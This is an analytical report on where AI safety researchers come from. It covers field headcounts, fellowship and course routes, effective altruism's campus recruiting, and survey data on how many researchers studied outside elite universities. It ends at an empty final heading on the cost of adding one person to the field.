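# Where successful AI safety researchers come from outside elite universities

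## How people enter AI safety research, and why recruiters chose a few campuses

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside them, and look for training methods that make them behave as their developers intend. Policy researchers study laws, standards and agreements between countries. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Non-profits such as METR, which measures what frontier models can do, are funded mostly by donations, and some professors run safety groups inside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a shift away from universities, which cannot match the companies' computing power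 or the non-profits' speed.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed recent headcount. McAleese listed the organisations he could find and estimated from their websites how many staff worked on safety. His total was about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time jobs count as one) in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from 400 in all in 2022. His technical list gives the UK AI Security Institute 50 posts, Anthropic 40 and METR 31. By a rough sorting of his table, university groups together have roughly 130 of about 620 technical posts.

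An academic who works on technical safety objected in the comments that this count covered people at organisations that brand themselves as AI safety, and that many others do the work without the label. McAleese agreed. The same critic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes, and the technical list has only one Chinese group, at Peking University. The count is also too high in places. An employee of one Cambridge centre on the policy list thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 posts belonged there.

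Counting authors gives a much larger field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers at the conferences it covered in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of accepted papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, with 20,690 authors, and used keyword matching to class 2,874 of the papers as purely about safety. The author total includes anyone who wrote even one relevant paper, so it is not a measure of the workforce. But author counts include researchers at universities with no labelled AI safety group, whom the first kind of count misses, and this matters for any claim about where safety researchers come from.

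### The usual steps

Most newcomers go through some or all of five steps: first contact with the subject, a reading group or course, a research project, a fellowship, and a job. Only two parts of this path, joining a student group and working in a professor's lab, require enrolment at a particular university. Both now have online substitutes, though these do not provide everything the originals do.

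First contact can happen anywhere. Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, published the career stories of eight people in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, got interested after someone handed him Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads the fellowship programme MATS, read the web forum LessWrong at school and came back to the subject years later through a student group. Bergal picked people whose work she thinks highly of, so the stories illustrate routes and cannot tell anyone how common each route is. (In her team's 2023 survey, a quarter of 329 respondents named a university group among their main influences.)

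The next step is structured reading, in which a small group works through a syllabus with a discussion leader. The campus route and the open route used the same material. The Harvard AI Safety Student Team ran a reading group on AI Safety Fundamentals, the name the non-profit BlueDot Impact formerly used for its online courses. Kidd, who did a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland in Australia, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course. Adam, another of Bergal's subjects, joined the Harvard group, where he made most of his close friends. At one of its retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, who leads the non-profit Redwood Research. Adam then applied to MATS, spent the programme at Redwood and has worked there since. An online student can get the same syllabus, and perhaps a good discussion leader, but is much less likely to meet a future employer.

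The third step is to do a first piece of research under supervision. On campus, this means finding a professor or doctoral student who works on safety, and few universities have one. Everybody else can apply to remote programmes. In AI Safety Camp, small teams work on a shared project, part-time and mostly online. SPAR, also part-time and remote, matches beginners with experienced mentors. Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, reports 309 mentees in 55 countries in the autumn 2025 round.

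A fellowship, the fourth step, is a selective, funded programme of some months in which a newcomer does research under an experienced mentor. MATS, mainly in Berkeley and London, is the best known. Anthropic's runs for four months, with workspaces in both places, and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. OpenAI's first cohort began in September 2026. Its fellows may work remotely, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI asks for no specific academic credentials. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists entry programmes for people outside the academic and company pipelines, most of which require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. The formal rules at this stage are therefore open, but informal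 barriers remain. OpenAI requires letters of reference, for instance, and a student whose lecturers include a known safety researcher will find a useful one more easily.

MATS interviewed team leads, founders and hiring managers in 2026 and described their hiring as hyper-selective, because organisations have too few senior people to supervise beginners and so look for recruits who can already work alone. Knowing the person who is hiring also helps. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that a stranger's application means extra work, whereas with someone he knows "it's just so much easier". At the hiring stage, living in the San Francisco Bay Area or London probably matters more than any degree.

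The last two steps also differ greatly in size, with far more fellowships than research posts. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation expect programmes to train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. That is more than three times McAleese's estimate of the number of people doing technical safety research in 2025. Some people take two fellowships, and the field is growing, but many fellows must be leaving without a research post.

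### Why recruiters began with a few universities

The habit of recruiting at certain universities came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Its members took up AI risk early, when most academics thought the subject eccentric, and its donors still fund much of the field. The movement grew largely through student groups, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports.

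In 2021 CEA's staff explained that "focus universities" were 19 student groups that got extra help, such as more one-to-one calls and a place in pilot programmes, on top of the online resources, event funding and advice it offered every group. CEA chose them mainly by each university's record of producing highly influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to university rankings, to regions whose global influence was growing fast, and to the group's own record and leadership.

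The staff named sixteen universities, some with more than one group: Harvard, Swarthmore, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Cambridge, Georgetown, Stanford, Hong Kong, Yale, Princeton, MIT, Caltech, Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and Pennsylvania. Twelve are in the United States and three in England, and all teach in English. Most would appear on any short list of elite, top-ranked universities, though Swarthmore, a small liberal arts college, would be missing from most world rankings.

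This is a reasonable way to find future senators and donors, because a small staff can make only so many calls and is likely to reach more future office-holders at campuses that produce many of them. It is less clearly a good way to find people who will be good at AI safety research. Nobel prizes and high office come decades after graduation, so the record describes students admitted a generation or two ago, and it covers influence of every sort. A university with an excellent mathematics department and few famous alumni would score poorly. CEA was not recruiting for AI safety alone, and the policy made more sense for its wider purpose.

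Once the first groups existed, personal ties shaped much of the later recruiting. MATS began as a part-time project of Stanford students. Another of Bergal's eight subjects, Aric, knew the leaders of Stanford's effective altruism group, and they invited him to help with community-building at MIT. People recruit where they have friends, and there were few recruiters in the late 2010s. 80,000 Hours estimated that only a few dozen people worked full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2017.

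Separate AI safety groups have since grown up beside the effective altruism ones. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, used to pay student organisers directly. It first passed the funding of effective altruism groups to CEA. In July 2025 it closed its university programme and handed support for most AI safety groups to Kairos, because it thought a specialist could do the job better. Kairos replaced both the old grants and its own support scheme with the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives student organisers money and mentors.

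The eligibility rule for Pathfinder is much wider than CEA's list. According to the *Pathfinder Fellowship* listing, students at any university in the world can apply if they lead an AI safety group or plan to found one, although the programme is selective. Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown quickly, from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and that Coefficient Giving has now committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an earlier grant of $886,285 for Kairos's work with university groups.

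Part of the new money will pay regional organisers who each look after many groups, which should help students at universities that nobody would have put on a focus list. But Kairos also plans to "scale up our efforts to seed new groups at top universities", so it still favours those universities when choosing where to start a group that no student has asked for. Students elsewhere can get the same support, but they have to ask for it first.

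### Four measures of success

Whether this pattern of recruitment works depends on what counts as a successful researcher. There are four measures in common use.

The simplest measure of success is a paid job in the field. Anyone can check it against staff pages, and most programmes report it. To assess its programmes, Kairos had an AI agent search for past participants in full-time safety roles, checked each one by hand, and found about 80 at what it considers core organisations. This measure misses independent researchers and academics who work on safety under another name. It also doesn't measure the quality of the work, and the number of jobs depends on how much donors and companies spend.

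Published work is a more direct measure of research success. Anthropic says that more than 80% of the fellows in its earlier cohorts produced papers or other public technical work. But a high rate is expected from a programme that exists to produce papers, and a person named on a ten-author paper may have contributed very little. Publication counts also understate the work of researchers inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely review drafts before release, and that researchers avoid projects they do not expect to get cleared. Policy researchers often write unpublished memos for officials.

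Another measure is a rating from a mentor or employer, the only one of the four that draws directly on someone's knowledge of how the researcher thinks. It is also the measure most affected by how close-knit the field is. The raters know one another, many trained in the same few places, and they may well give higher ratings to the kind of person they are used to. Mentors also have different standards. Nobody rates applicants whom every programme turned down, so a study of mentors' ratings can compare only people who were accepted somewhere.

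The last measure of success is influential work, meaning research that other people build on or that changes what a company or government does. Most funders would say they are paying for this. Influence takes years to show, so it is almost useless for judging people who entered the field in 2024 or 2025. It also depends partly on fashion and money. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model) misguided, and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers close to it. If he is right, some researchers in that area became influential because those people liked the topic. Even if he is wrong, a researcher in Berkeley has an easier time getting noticed than an equally good one in Jakarta.

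The measures can also give different results for the same programme, because people who train researchers generally believe that a few people do a very large share of the valuable work. As evidence, 80,000 Hours says that some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, that only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. Kairos makes the same assumption in its planning and focuses mostly on roughly the top tenth of people in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder.

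If researchers' impact is heavy-tailed, a programme that places thirty competent researchers may have done less good than one that places three, one of whom founds an important line of work. Headcounts cannot show this difference. The evidence for heavy tails is fairly thin, however. Kairos says that it assumes them, and employers' views of the gap between job candidates do not measure what those candidates would go on to produce. The assumption gives recruiters good reason to look for exceptional people, but no particular reason to think they all attended elite universities such as Stanford.

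### Yield and attributable entrants

A programme's *yield* is the share of its participants who later work in AI safety. An *attributable entrant* is someone who works in the field but would not be doing so without the programme.

A programme can have a higher yield than another, meaning a larger share of its participants later work in AI safety, and still add fewer people to the field. In an invented example, a fellowship takes 100 people and 60 later work in AI safety, a yield of 60%. But it chose strong applicants who were already committed, and 50 of the 60 would have entered the field anyway, so it added only 10. An online course takes 1,000 people and 40 later work in the field, a yield of 4%. Of those 40, 25 would never have considered the field without the course. The fellowship's yield is fifteen times higher, but the course added more people. The fellowship still added more per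 participant, 10% against 2.5%, so a funder would want to know how much a place on each one costs.

Selective programmes tend to have high yields for exactly this reason. When MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, the figure is a yield. Attributable entrants are much harder to count, since nobody can observe what a person would have done otherwise, and the organisations have to estimate. 80,000 Hours does it by assumption in the case of BlueDot Impact: nearly 1,000 of the people it has reached now hold full-time safety roles, and if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to enter, that is worth nearly 100 careers. The 10% is a supposition, and at 2% the answer would be 20. (The 1,000 is itself surprising next to McAleese's total of 1,100 for the whole field, and suggests either that his count was too low or that 80,000 Hours has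 a looser idea of a safety role.)

Kairos relies on more evidence. It surveys participants before and after its programmes, and it notes that many of the 80 people it placed had no previous contact with any other AI safety programme. From this it concludes that a large fraction of the placements happened mainly because of its work. That may be true, but a student keen enough to apply to Kairos might have applied somewhere else the following term, and neither the surveys nor the record of past contacts can rule that out.

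## How many safety researchers studied outside elite universities

Nobody appears to have published a census of AI safety researchers by the university they attended. The closest substitute is a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of people whose careers it considered especially promising. In that survey, 39% of respondents had never studied at a university on the funder's list of the world's top 15, and 56% had not done their undergraduate studies at one. These figures are limited evidence about AI safety researchers, because many respondents did not work on AI and the funder found them by asking its own contacts.

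### Who is elite and who is outside

An elite university is one on a stated short list of top-ranked institutions. There is no correct list, so every figure depends on which list was used and which part of a person's education was checked against it. In some counts, "outside" means that someone was an undergraduate at an unlisted university, and in others it means that they never attended a listed one.

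A researcher who graduated from an American state university and then did a doctorate at Oxford counts as coming from outside elite universities only if the count is limited to undergraduate study. That count is the relevant one for judging whom campus recruiters miss, because student groups recruit mostly undergraduates, and they probably would have missed her. But her case doesn't show that people can enter the field without a famous university on their CV.

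A graduate of a French *grande école* may have passed a harder entrance exam than most Oxford students, yet her school may be missing from every top-15 list. World rankings give most weight to research output and international reputation, and small or specialised schools do badly on both. Employers in Paris would not consider her an outsider, but she counts as one here because a recruiter who only visits campuses in England and the United States would never meet her.

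Open Philanthropy's list also leaves out liberal-arts colleges such as Swarthmore, because it is based on two world rankings that exclude colleges offering only undergraduate degrees. Swarthmore graduates therefore counted as outsiders in these statistics, even though Swarthmore is one of the Centre for Effective Altruism's focus universities.

People with no degree count as outside elite universities by any definition, but they are easily left out of the data. Surveys usually ask which universities people attended and calculate percentages from the answers, so a self-taught programmer who skips the question isn't counted.

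The last case is a Cambridge student who takes an open online course and later becomes a safety researcher. She is elite by any list, but she used an open route, meaning one that does not require being at a particular university. The reverse also happens, when people enter the field through a campus group at a university outside the usual short lists. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their campus group had more than 15 members placed in AI safety roles that academic year, which they call an outlier. Georgia Tech has a strong reputation in computing, but it was not among the focus universities and would not make a general world top 15.

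If an open course produces successful researchers, that doesn't show they came from outside elite universities. Most of them could have been people at Cambridge and Stanford who found an evening course more convenient than the local reading group.

### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a survey between September and November 2020 to find out which organisations, books, groups and people had drawn newcomers into what it called longtermist priority work. Longtermists hold that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. In practice, the work meant reducing risks from advanced AI, preventing engineered pandemics and similar biological disasters, and building the effective altruism movement. Eli Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grantmaking in this area.

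Rose explains that Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in several fields, including technical AI safety, to recommend people to invite. Invitees were supposed to be doing longtermist work or interested in it, and to know effective altruism well enough that a long personal questionnaire wouldn't seem strange. Open Philanthropy or its advisers also had to think the person's career had high expected value, and to have raised their opinion of it considerably since mid-2017. As a rough test, Rose told advisers to name people they would spend at least a few hours a year helping, and for whom they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see them permanently excluded from the field.

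They invited 242 people, and 217 answered in return for a $200 payment or charitable donation. The questionnaire probably took about three hours. Most questions were about influences on the respondents' careers, but some were about their level of education and where they had studied.

Open Philanthropy made its top-15 list by averaging the QS world rankings for 2019 and the Times Higher Education rankings for 2020. Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Oxford and Cambridge were on it. The results were as follows:

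- 61% of respondents had studied at a top-15 university at some level, or were doing so.
- 44% had been undergraduates at one, or still were.
- Adding the University of California, Berkeley, which just missed the list, would raise the 61% to 66%.

Open Philanthropy thought Berkeley was the only university that would plausibly matter much if added on its own to the list of elite universities, because the universities its respondents had most often attended were near the top of any such list. It did not test the effect of adding liberal-arts colleges.

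The difference between 61% and 44% is about 37 people, if all 217 answered the question. These people, more than a quarter of the 61%, attended a top-15 university only as graduate students, like the state-university graduate with the Oxford doctorate. Some of them may have chosen their university because they were already interested in AI safety. Oxford was popular for graduate study, probably in part because it was home to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two research centres founded by people in or near the movement. The 44% is therefore the better guide to how many future researchers an undergraduate recruiter at these universities could have met.

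Open Philanthropy also had a small group of advisers weight each respondent by the expected altruistic value of their career, so someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with a weight of 50. Respondents who had studied at a top-15 university as undergraduates made up 44% of the total by both headcount and weight, and the share who had studied at one at any level was also similar by both measures. The advisers therefore gave people from top-15 universities about the same average weight as everyone else.

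This is a little surprising, but it is weak evidence against the argument for recruiting at elite universities, which is that their students turn out to be more valuable. Rose warns that the weights were guesses, and that people who had been around longer tended to get higher ones. A few respondents had far larger weights than the rest, so one or two people could have moved the result. People from obscure universities may also have had to be more impressive to get an invitation, in which case those who were invited should look at least as good as the other respondents.

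### MIT against Oxford and Cambridge

Elite universities also differed in how many of the survey's respondents they had taught relative to their size. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, and 8% at each of Oxford and Cambridge, but MIT had only about 4,500 undergraduates in 2019, while Oxford and Cambridge had about 12,000 each. That is roughly 15 respondents from MIT, or 3.4 per thousand undergraduates, and 17 from Oxford, or 1.4 per thousand. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, and Harvard's and Stanford's were similar to Oxford's and Cambridge's.

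Enrolment is a slightly misleading denominator because many English degrees take three years and most American ones take four. Oxford's 12,000 students therefore produce more graduates a year than 12,000 at an American university would, so MIT's lead would be larger per graduate.

MIT's students turned up at about twice the Oxford rate without much help from a local group, so good student groups can't easily explain the lead. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received the vast majority of the credit that respondents gave to groups at top-15 universities. He names MIT and Princeton as places where a group might have achieved much more.

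One likely reason is that 68% of respondents had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and MIT mostly teaches those subjects. The gap might shrink a good deal if only physics and computer science students were compared. Chance may also play some part, since the comparison is between 15 people and 17. Open Philanthropy noted that Oxford and Cambridge were much further ahead in the broader EA Survey, and said it didn't know why its own sample was different.

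### How the choice of respondents affects the figures

The 25 people who didn't answer could not have changed the 61% figure much. It would fall to about 55% if they had all studied outside the top 15, and rise to about 65% if they had all studied inside it.

The choice of whom to invite could have changed the 61% a great deal. The advisers recommended people they knew of, and Open Philanthropy chose the advisers for being well networked. A gifted student in Warsaw or São Paulo who had never met an adviser was very unlikely to be invited. Rose expected to have missed many people this way. Because the movement's networks had grown around a few campuses, the people missed were probably more likely to have studied elsewhere, which would make the 61% too high as an estimate for everyone doing good work at the time. Some advisers also worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

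People who had left did not appear either. Rose describes the results as "primarily data about success stories". Suppose two students become interested in AI safety, one at Stanford and one at a university with no group, no local researchers and nobody to write a useful reference. If students like the second are more likely to give up, elite graduates will make up a larger share of the successes than of the people who started.

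The survey is also old. On average, respondents first heard about effective altruism in 2015, at age 20, and Rose thought that most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. SPAR, the remote mentoring programme, did not exist then, and neither did the student-group support that Kairos now provides. By McAleese's count, most jobs in the field are newer than the survey.

Finally, the respondents were longtermists in general. Some worked on biosecurity or community-building, and a substantial fraction had not settled on a cause. Technical AI researchers might well have more doctorates and MIT degrees than the community-builders, or their field might have been more open to self-taught people than the others were. The university figures combine all the respondents, so they can't show which is true.

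### The wider effective altruism community

The EA Survey covers the pool from which many safety researchers came, though it does not measure safety researchers themselves either. Anyone who identifies with effective altruism can fill it in. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 1,556 people named the universities they had attended as undergraduates, and 310 of them (about 20%) had attended one of the world's top 20. Oxford and Cambridge accounted for 7.7% of responses, and the Ivy League, eight American universities including Harvard and Yale, for another 6.8%.

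Open Philanthropy recalculated this share using its own top-15 list and got about 15%. The share among its own respondents was 44%, calculated the same way.

The EA Survey also has weaknesses. It reaches people mainly through the movement's newsletters and websites, and nobody knows the makeup of the whole movement. Of the 2,513 valid respondents, 957 gave no usable university. Some had no degree, since 6% of respondents neither had nor were working towards a post-school qualification. If none of the 957 attended a top-20 university, the top-20 share would be 12%. On the other hand, Rethink Charity thought the combined share for Oxford, Cambridge and the Ivy League was probably an underestimate, because the question left out graduate study.

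Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked about universities attended at any stage, and 8.7% of respondents had been to Oxford or Cambridge. That was only one point more than the share who had been undergraduates there in the previous year's survey. Graduate study therefore seems to have added few people from elite universities in the wider community. It added 17 points in Open Philanthropy's sample, but that figure covers fifteen universities rather than two.

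In the 2020 survey, 17.2% of respondents said they were the first generation of their family to go to university. This doesn't measure how many studied outside elite universities, since first-generation students can attend them too. The figure was 11.5% among respondents living in the United States, while a third of American students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college. Rethink Priorities warned against reading much into such comparisons, because the share of first-generation students varies between countries and has fallen over time.

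Rethink Priorities, the research non-profit that analyses the EA Survey, has also counted how many of its own staff had been at elite universities. Around 2022, 13 of the 41 people on its research and executive teams had done some of their education or a postdoc at a top-25 university. Five of the 12 who managed other people had done so. The organisation works on animal welfare and global health as well as AI, so the count is not limited to AI safety researchers.

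These figures use different lists and rules, and only some of them are comparable.

| Group | Study counted | List | Share from a listed university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's respondents, 2020 | Undergraduate | Its top 15 | 44% |
| Open Philanthropy's respondents, 2020 | Any | Its top 15 | 61% |
| EA Survey, 2019 | Undergraduate | Open Philanthropy's top 15 | About 15% |
| EA Survey, 2019 | Undergraduate | Top 20 | 20% |
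| EA Survey, 2024 | Any | Top 25 | Almost 30% |
| Rethink Priorities staff, about 2022 | Any, or a postdoctoral job | Top 25 | 32% |

The EA Survey figure rose from 20% to almost 30%, but the 2024 figure includes graduate study and adds five universities to the list. Either change would raise the figure, so the rise does not mean that the movement became more elite.

### Why the funder's group was more elite

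Suppose the movement had 2,000 members in 2020 and 15% of them, or 300, had been undergraduates at a top-15 university. Open Philanthropy's respondents included about 95 such people and 122 others, or about 32% of the 300 and 7% of the remaining 1,700. If the EA Survey's 15% is about right, a member from a top-15 university was more than four times as likely to be a respondent as a member from elsewhere. This ratio doesn't depend on the movement's true size.

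One explanation is that top universities choose students partly for academic talent, which research requires, so any fair search for promising researchers should find more of them there. The high rate at MIT fits this explanation, since its student group had done so little. The equal weights fit it less well, because one might expect people from these universities to have stood out within the group too, though they could have had the same average for the reasons already given.

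Another explanation is that students at elite universities had earlier and better contact with the movement. An Oxford undergraduate in 2015 could join one of its largest groups and hear the Future of Humanity Institute's researchers speak. Rose found that the Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard groups accounted for 40–55% of the impact that respondents attributed to all local and university groups. But groups and discussion platforms together had only 10–20% of the total impact of everything the survey asked about by name, so these four groups had at most about 11%. Contact could still explain much of the difference through other channels. By one of the survey's measures, conversations with particular people had about 30% of the credit, and a student is much more likely to have those conversations in a city where such people live.

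The advisers may also have been more likely to notice graduates of elite universities, and so to recommend them over equally good people who had not been to the right seminars. This would inflate the elite share in the survey without any difference in talent or commitment. Students at these universities could perhaps also better afford deep involvement, such as unpaid projects, travel to conferences and a move to an expensive city. Open Philanthropy's respondents were much more engaged with the movement than the EA Survey's.

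Rethink Priorities uses test tasks in hiring, and doesn't collect data on applicants' universities or judge applicants by them. About 32% of its staff (13 of 41) attended a top-25 university, very close to the share in the 2024 EA Survey. If elite graduates were much better at this kind of work, one would expect their share to rise sharply after a round of tests, as it did when advisers chose. But the sample is small, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the most able graduates may have applied for better-known jobs instead. The comparison therefore makes the visibility explanation only somewhat more likely.

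### Newer counts

More recent data on safety researchers mostly record where they work. For example, *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship among 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. Elite universities ranked highest on a measure that gives institutions high scores for collaborating with other well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers but ranked much lower because their researchers wrote more often with colleagues at the same company.

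Affiliation data don't show how many safety researchers studied at elite universities, because they record where researchers work rather than where they studied. A University of Queensland graduate who takes a post at Berkeley appears under Berkeley, and a Stanford graduate at Anthropic appears under Anthropic. The students who compiled the data also chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the canon, and checked their choice against reading lists, including one from a Berkeley research centre and a Harvard course syllabus. Commenters pointed out that MATS alone has contributed to around 185 papers, and that fellowships borrow mentors from universities. The students agreed that fellows might be listing their graduate programmes as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

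Many authors work at companies, so their affiliations don't show where they studied. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divides the credit for each safety and reliability paper among its authors' institutions. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the academic institutions it covers received credit equivalent to 438 papers and the companies 255, more than a third of the total.

The answer also depends on which authors are counted. In the neighbouring field of AI bias research, *Whose fairness?* (2026) measures concentration across institutions with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every institution contributes equally and approaches one when a single institution contributes everything. The coefficient was 0.59 across the 703 institutions of all authors, but 0.39 across the 369 institutions of first authors, who usually do most of the work on a paper. Research leadership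 was thus less concentrated than authorship as a whole. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI safety, and it would still only show where researchers work, not where they studied.

Fellowships know where their participants studied but rarely publish it. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* breaks applicants down by degree level, not by university. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* tracks what more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes did next, based on a manual review of their profiles. Such profiles usually include education, so they could also be used to count universities. More than 200 of the profiles are from MATS and only 11 from one of the smaller programmes, so a plain average would be weighted towards MATS. More than 10% of the fellows did another fellowship afterwards, so a careless count would include them twice.

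Published biographies are a poorer source because some don't name a university. On the ERA fellowship's *Our Fellows* page, one biography mentions a doctorate in progress at Warwick, another mentions both University College London and Cambridge, and a third mentions a physics degree but no university. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes a University of Michigan graduate and a former journalist with a background in theoretical physics and no named university. People who attended a famous university have more reason to mention it, so a count based on biographies would probably overstate the share of fellows from elite universities.

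### What a proper count would need

A census would need a list of researchers that doesn't depend on anyone's contacts. It could start with the staff pages of the organisations in McAleese's count, then add fellowship alumni, independent researchers and people who have published safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Including the conference papers would catch academics who do safety work but aren't labelled safety researchers. People who appeared in several of these sources would need to have the same chance of selection as people who appeared in one.

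In a field of 1,100 people, a random sample of about 285 would estimate the share from elite universities to within five percentage points, at a 95% confidence level. Paying each of them $200, as Open Philanthropy did, would cost $57,000. Researchers seem willing to answer questions about themselves. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers on subjects including demographics and personality.

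The questionnaire should ask for every institution attended, with the level, subject, country and dates, and whether the person finished. Anyone could then apply their preferred list of elite universities, including a national one that recognised the *grandes écoles*. The questionnaire should also ask when the person first became interested in AI safety, to separate those who found the subject at Oxford from those who went there because of it. A question about courses, groups and fellowships would help distinguish how people entered the field from where they studied.

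Even a perfect census of where safety researchers studied would need a comparison group. A finding that 40% of them had been undergraduates at a top-15 university would be alarming if the figure for machine-learning researchers generally were 10%, but unremarkable if it were 35%. The census would also leave out everyone who tried to enter the field and failed. Finding out whether they included able people from less famous universities would require following up the applicants whom fellowships and employers rejected.

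## What open online courses have produced

Open online courses are the obvious way into AI safety for people far from the campuses that recruiters visit. The fullest evidence of what one course produced comes from BlueDot Impact, which runs the best-known courses and studied its own 2022 students. BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 people it offered a place already worked on AI safety, and that 123 did two years later. It judged that at most 20 of those 123 had entered the field because of the course. The study doesn't record where any of the students went to university.

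### From a Cambridge reading group to an online course

The best-known open route into AI safety began at Cambridge, one of the Centre for Effective Altruism's focus universities. In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity there was a group that met to discuss papers and blog posts. Newcomers often felt lost and stopped coming, and experienced members learned little. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a syllabus that took people through the subject in order, and EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, began running it online in 2021. According to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, the call for applicants to the early 2022 round, the previous round had about 150 participants and 25 discussion leaders from around the world. The organisers founded BlueDot in 2022, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*.

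Applicants sent a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their AI safety experience and career plans. The organisers grouped people with similar technical backgrounds and looked for a meeting time that suited everyone's time zone. In a later version, described in AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, students read for two or three hours a week and then joined a two-hour video call with about five others and a facilitator. After eight weeks, they spent four weeks on a project of their own. The course took about 60 hours, at roughly five hours a week, which a person can fit around a job or a degree.

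The syllabus is free to read, so an applicant mainly gains a discussion group. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, a review of one round for BlueDot, Jones (2024) reported that students valued the discussions for helping them understand the readings, meet people and keep up with the work. Even so, attendance had fallen to 67% by the eighth session. Half of the students submitted a project, up from 17% in the February 2023 round.

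BlueDot Impact's current technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, is shorter, at 30 hours over six days or six weeks. It is free, and people take it in groups of about eight. The project is now a separate programme that people apply to after finishing the course.

### What happened to the 2022 students

BlueDot Impact published its study in 2024, written by one of the two people who had run the course. The course had 450 applicants. Staff arrived at the starting figure of 18 by reading the CV, experience and plans in each application and deciding who was already working on AI safety. BlueDot doesn't explain how it classified borderline cases, such as a doctoral student in machine learning with one relevant paper.

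For the later figure of 123, staff searched online for each former student, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also surveyed the alumni in January 2024. The count could easily miss people who had moved into the field but put nothing about it online. "Motivated by AI safety" is also a loose test that includes people who organise events or recruit for the field as well as researchers, so the 123 are people working about full-time on AI safety in some capacity. The study doesn't give the number of researchers among them or the number of alumni who answered the survey.

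BlueDot reports the 123 as 37% of 342, and put the 37% in the title when it posted the study on the forum LessWrong as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). The correct figure is 36%. BlueDot may have left out a few people who had turned down their places, since a base of about 332 would give 37%, but it states the base as 342 throughout. The error is too small to affect anything else.

A bigger problem with the percentage is that BlueDot did not know who had taken the course. It kept no reliable attendance records in 2022 and could not tell whether people did the readings. Its conclusion calls the 123 "graduates", but someone who accepted a place, came to one session and later found a safety job would be among them. (In the 2021 round, about 120 of 168 students attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.)

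BlueDot then subtracted the 18 from the 123 to get 105 new entrants, which assumes that all 18 were still in the field. In their applications, 85 of the 105 had said that they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least tentative plans. The other 20 had either intended a different career or done no career planning. BlueDot compared the 20 people's earlier plans with what they went on to do, read their survey answers, and concluded that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course. Later in the same study, it credits the course with all 20.

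This method is better than asking people afterwards whether a course changed their lives, because BlueDot had recorded their plans before the course began. The result could still be too high or too low. Applicants wanted a place and so had a reason to sound committed, which means some of the 85 may have been less sure of their plans than they claimed. A few of those would probably have given up without the course, and BlueDot's figure of 20 excludes them.

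The figure of 20 may also be too high. Everyone in the group had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment, so most were probably already interested in the subject. A student with no career plans in January 2022 might well have made some by 2024 without the course, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and the number of safety jobs grew. The organisers also wrote the survey, and alumni who liked them may have given the course too much credit.

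An earlier survey supports the view that most students were already inclined towards the field. After the 2021 round, 83 of the 168 participants filled in a feedback form. On average, they put their chance of a career in AI safety at 68% and recalled that it had been 57.5% before the course. Respondents were probably keener than the other participants, and the pre-course figure relies on their memory.

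### The cost of adding one person to the field

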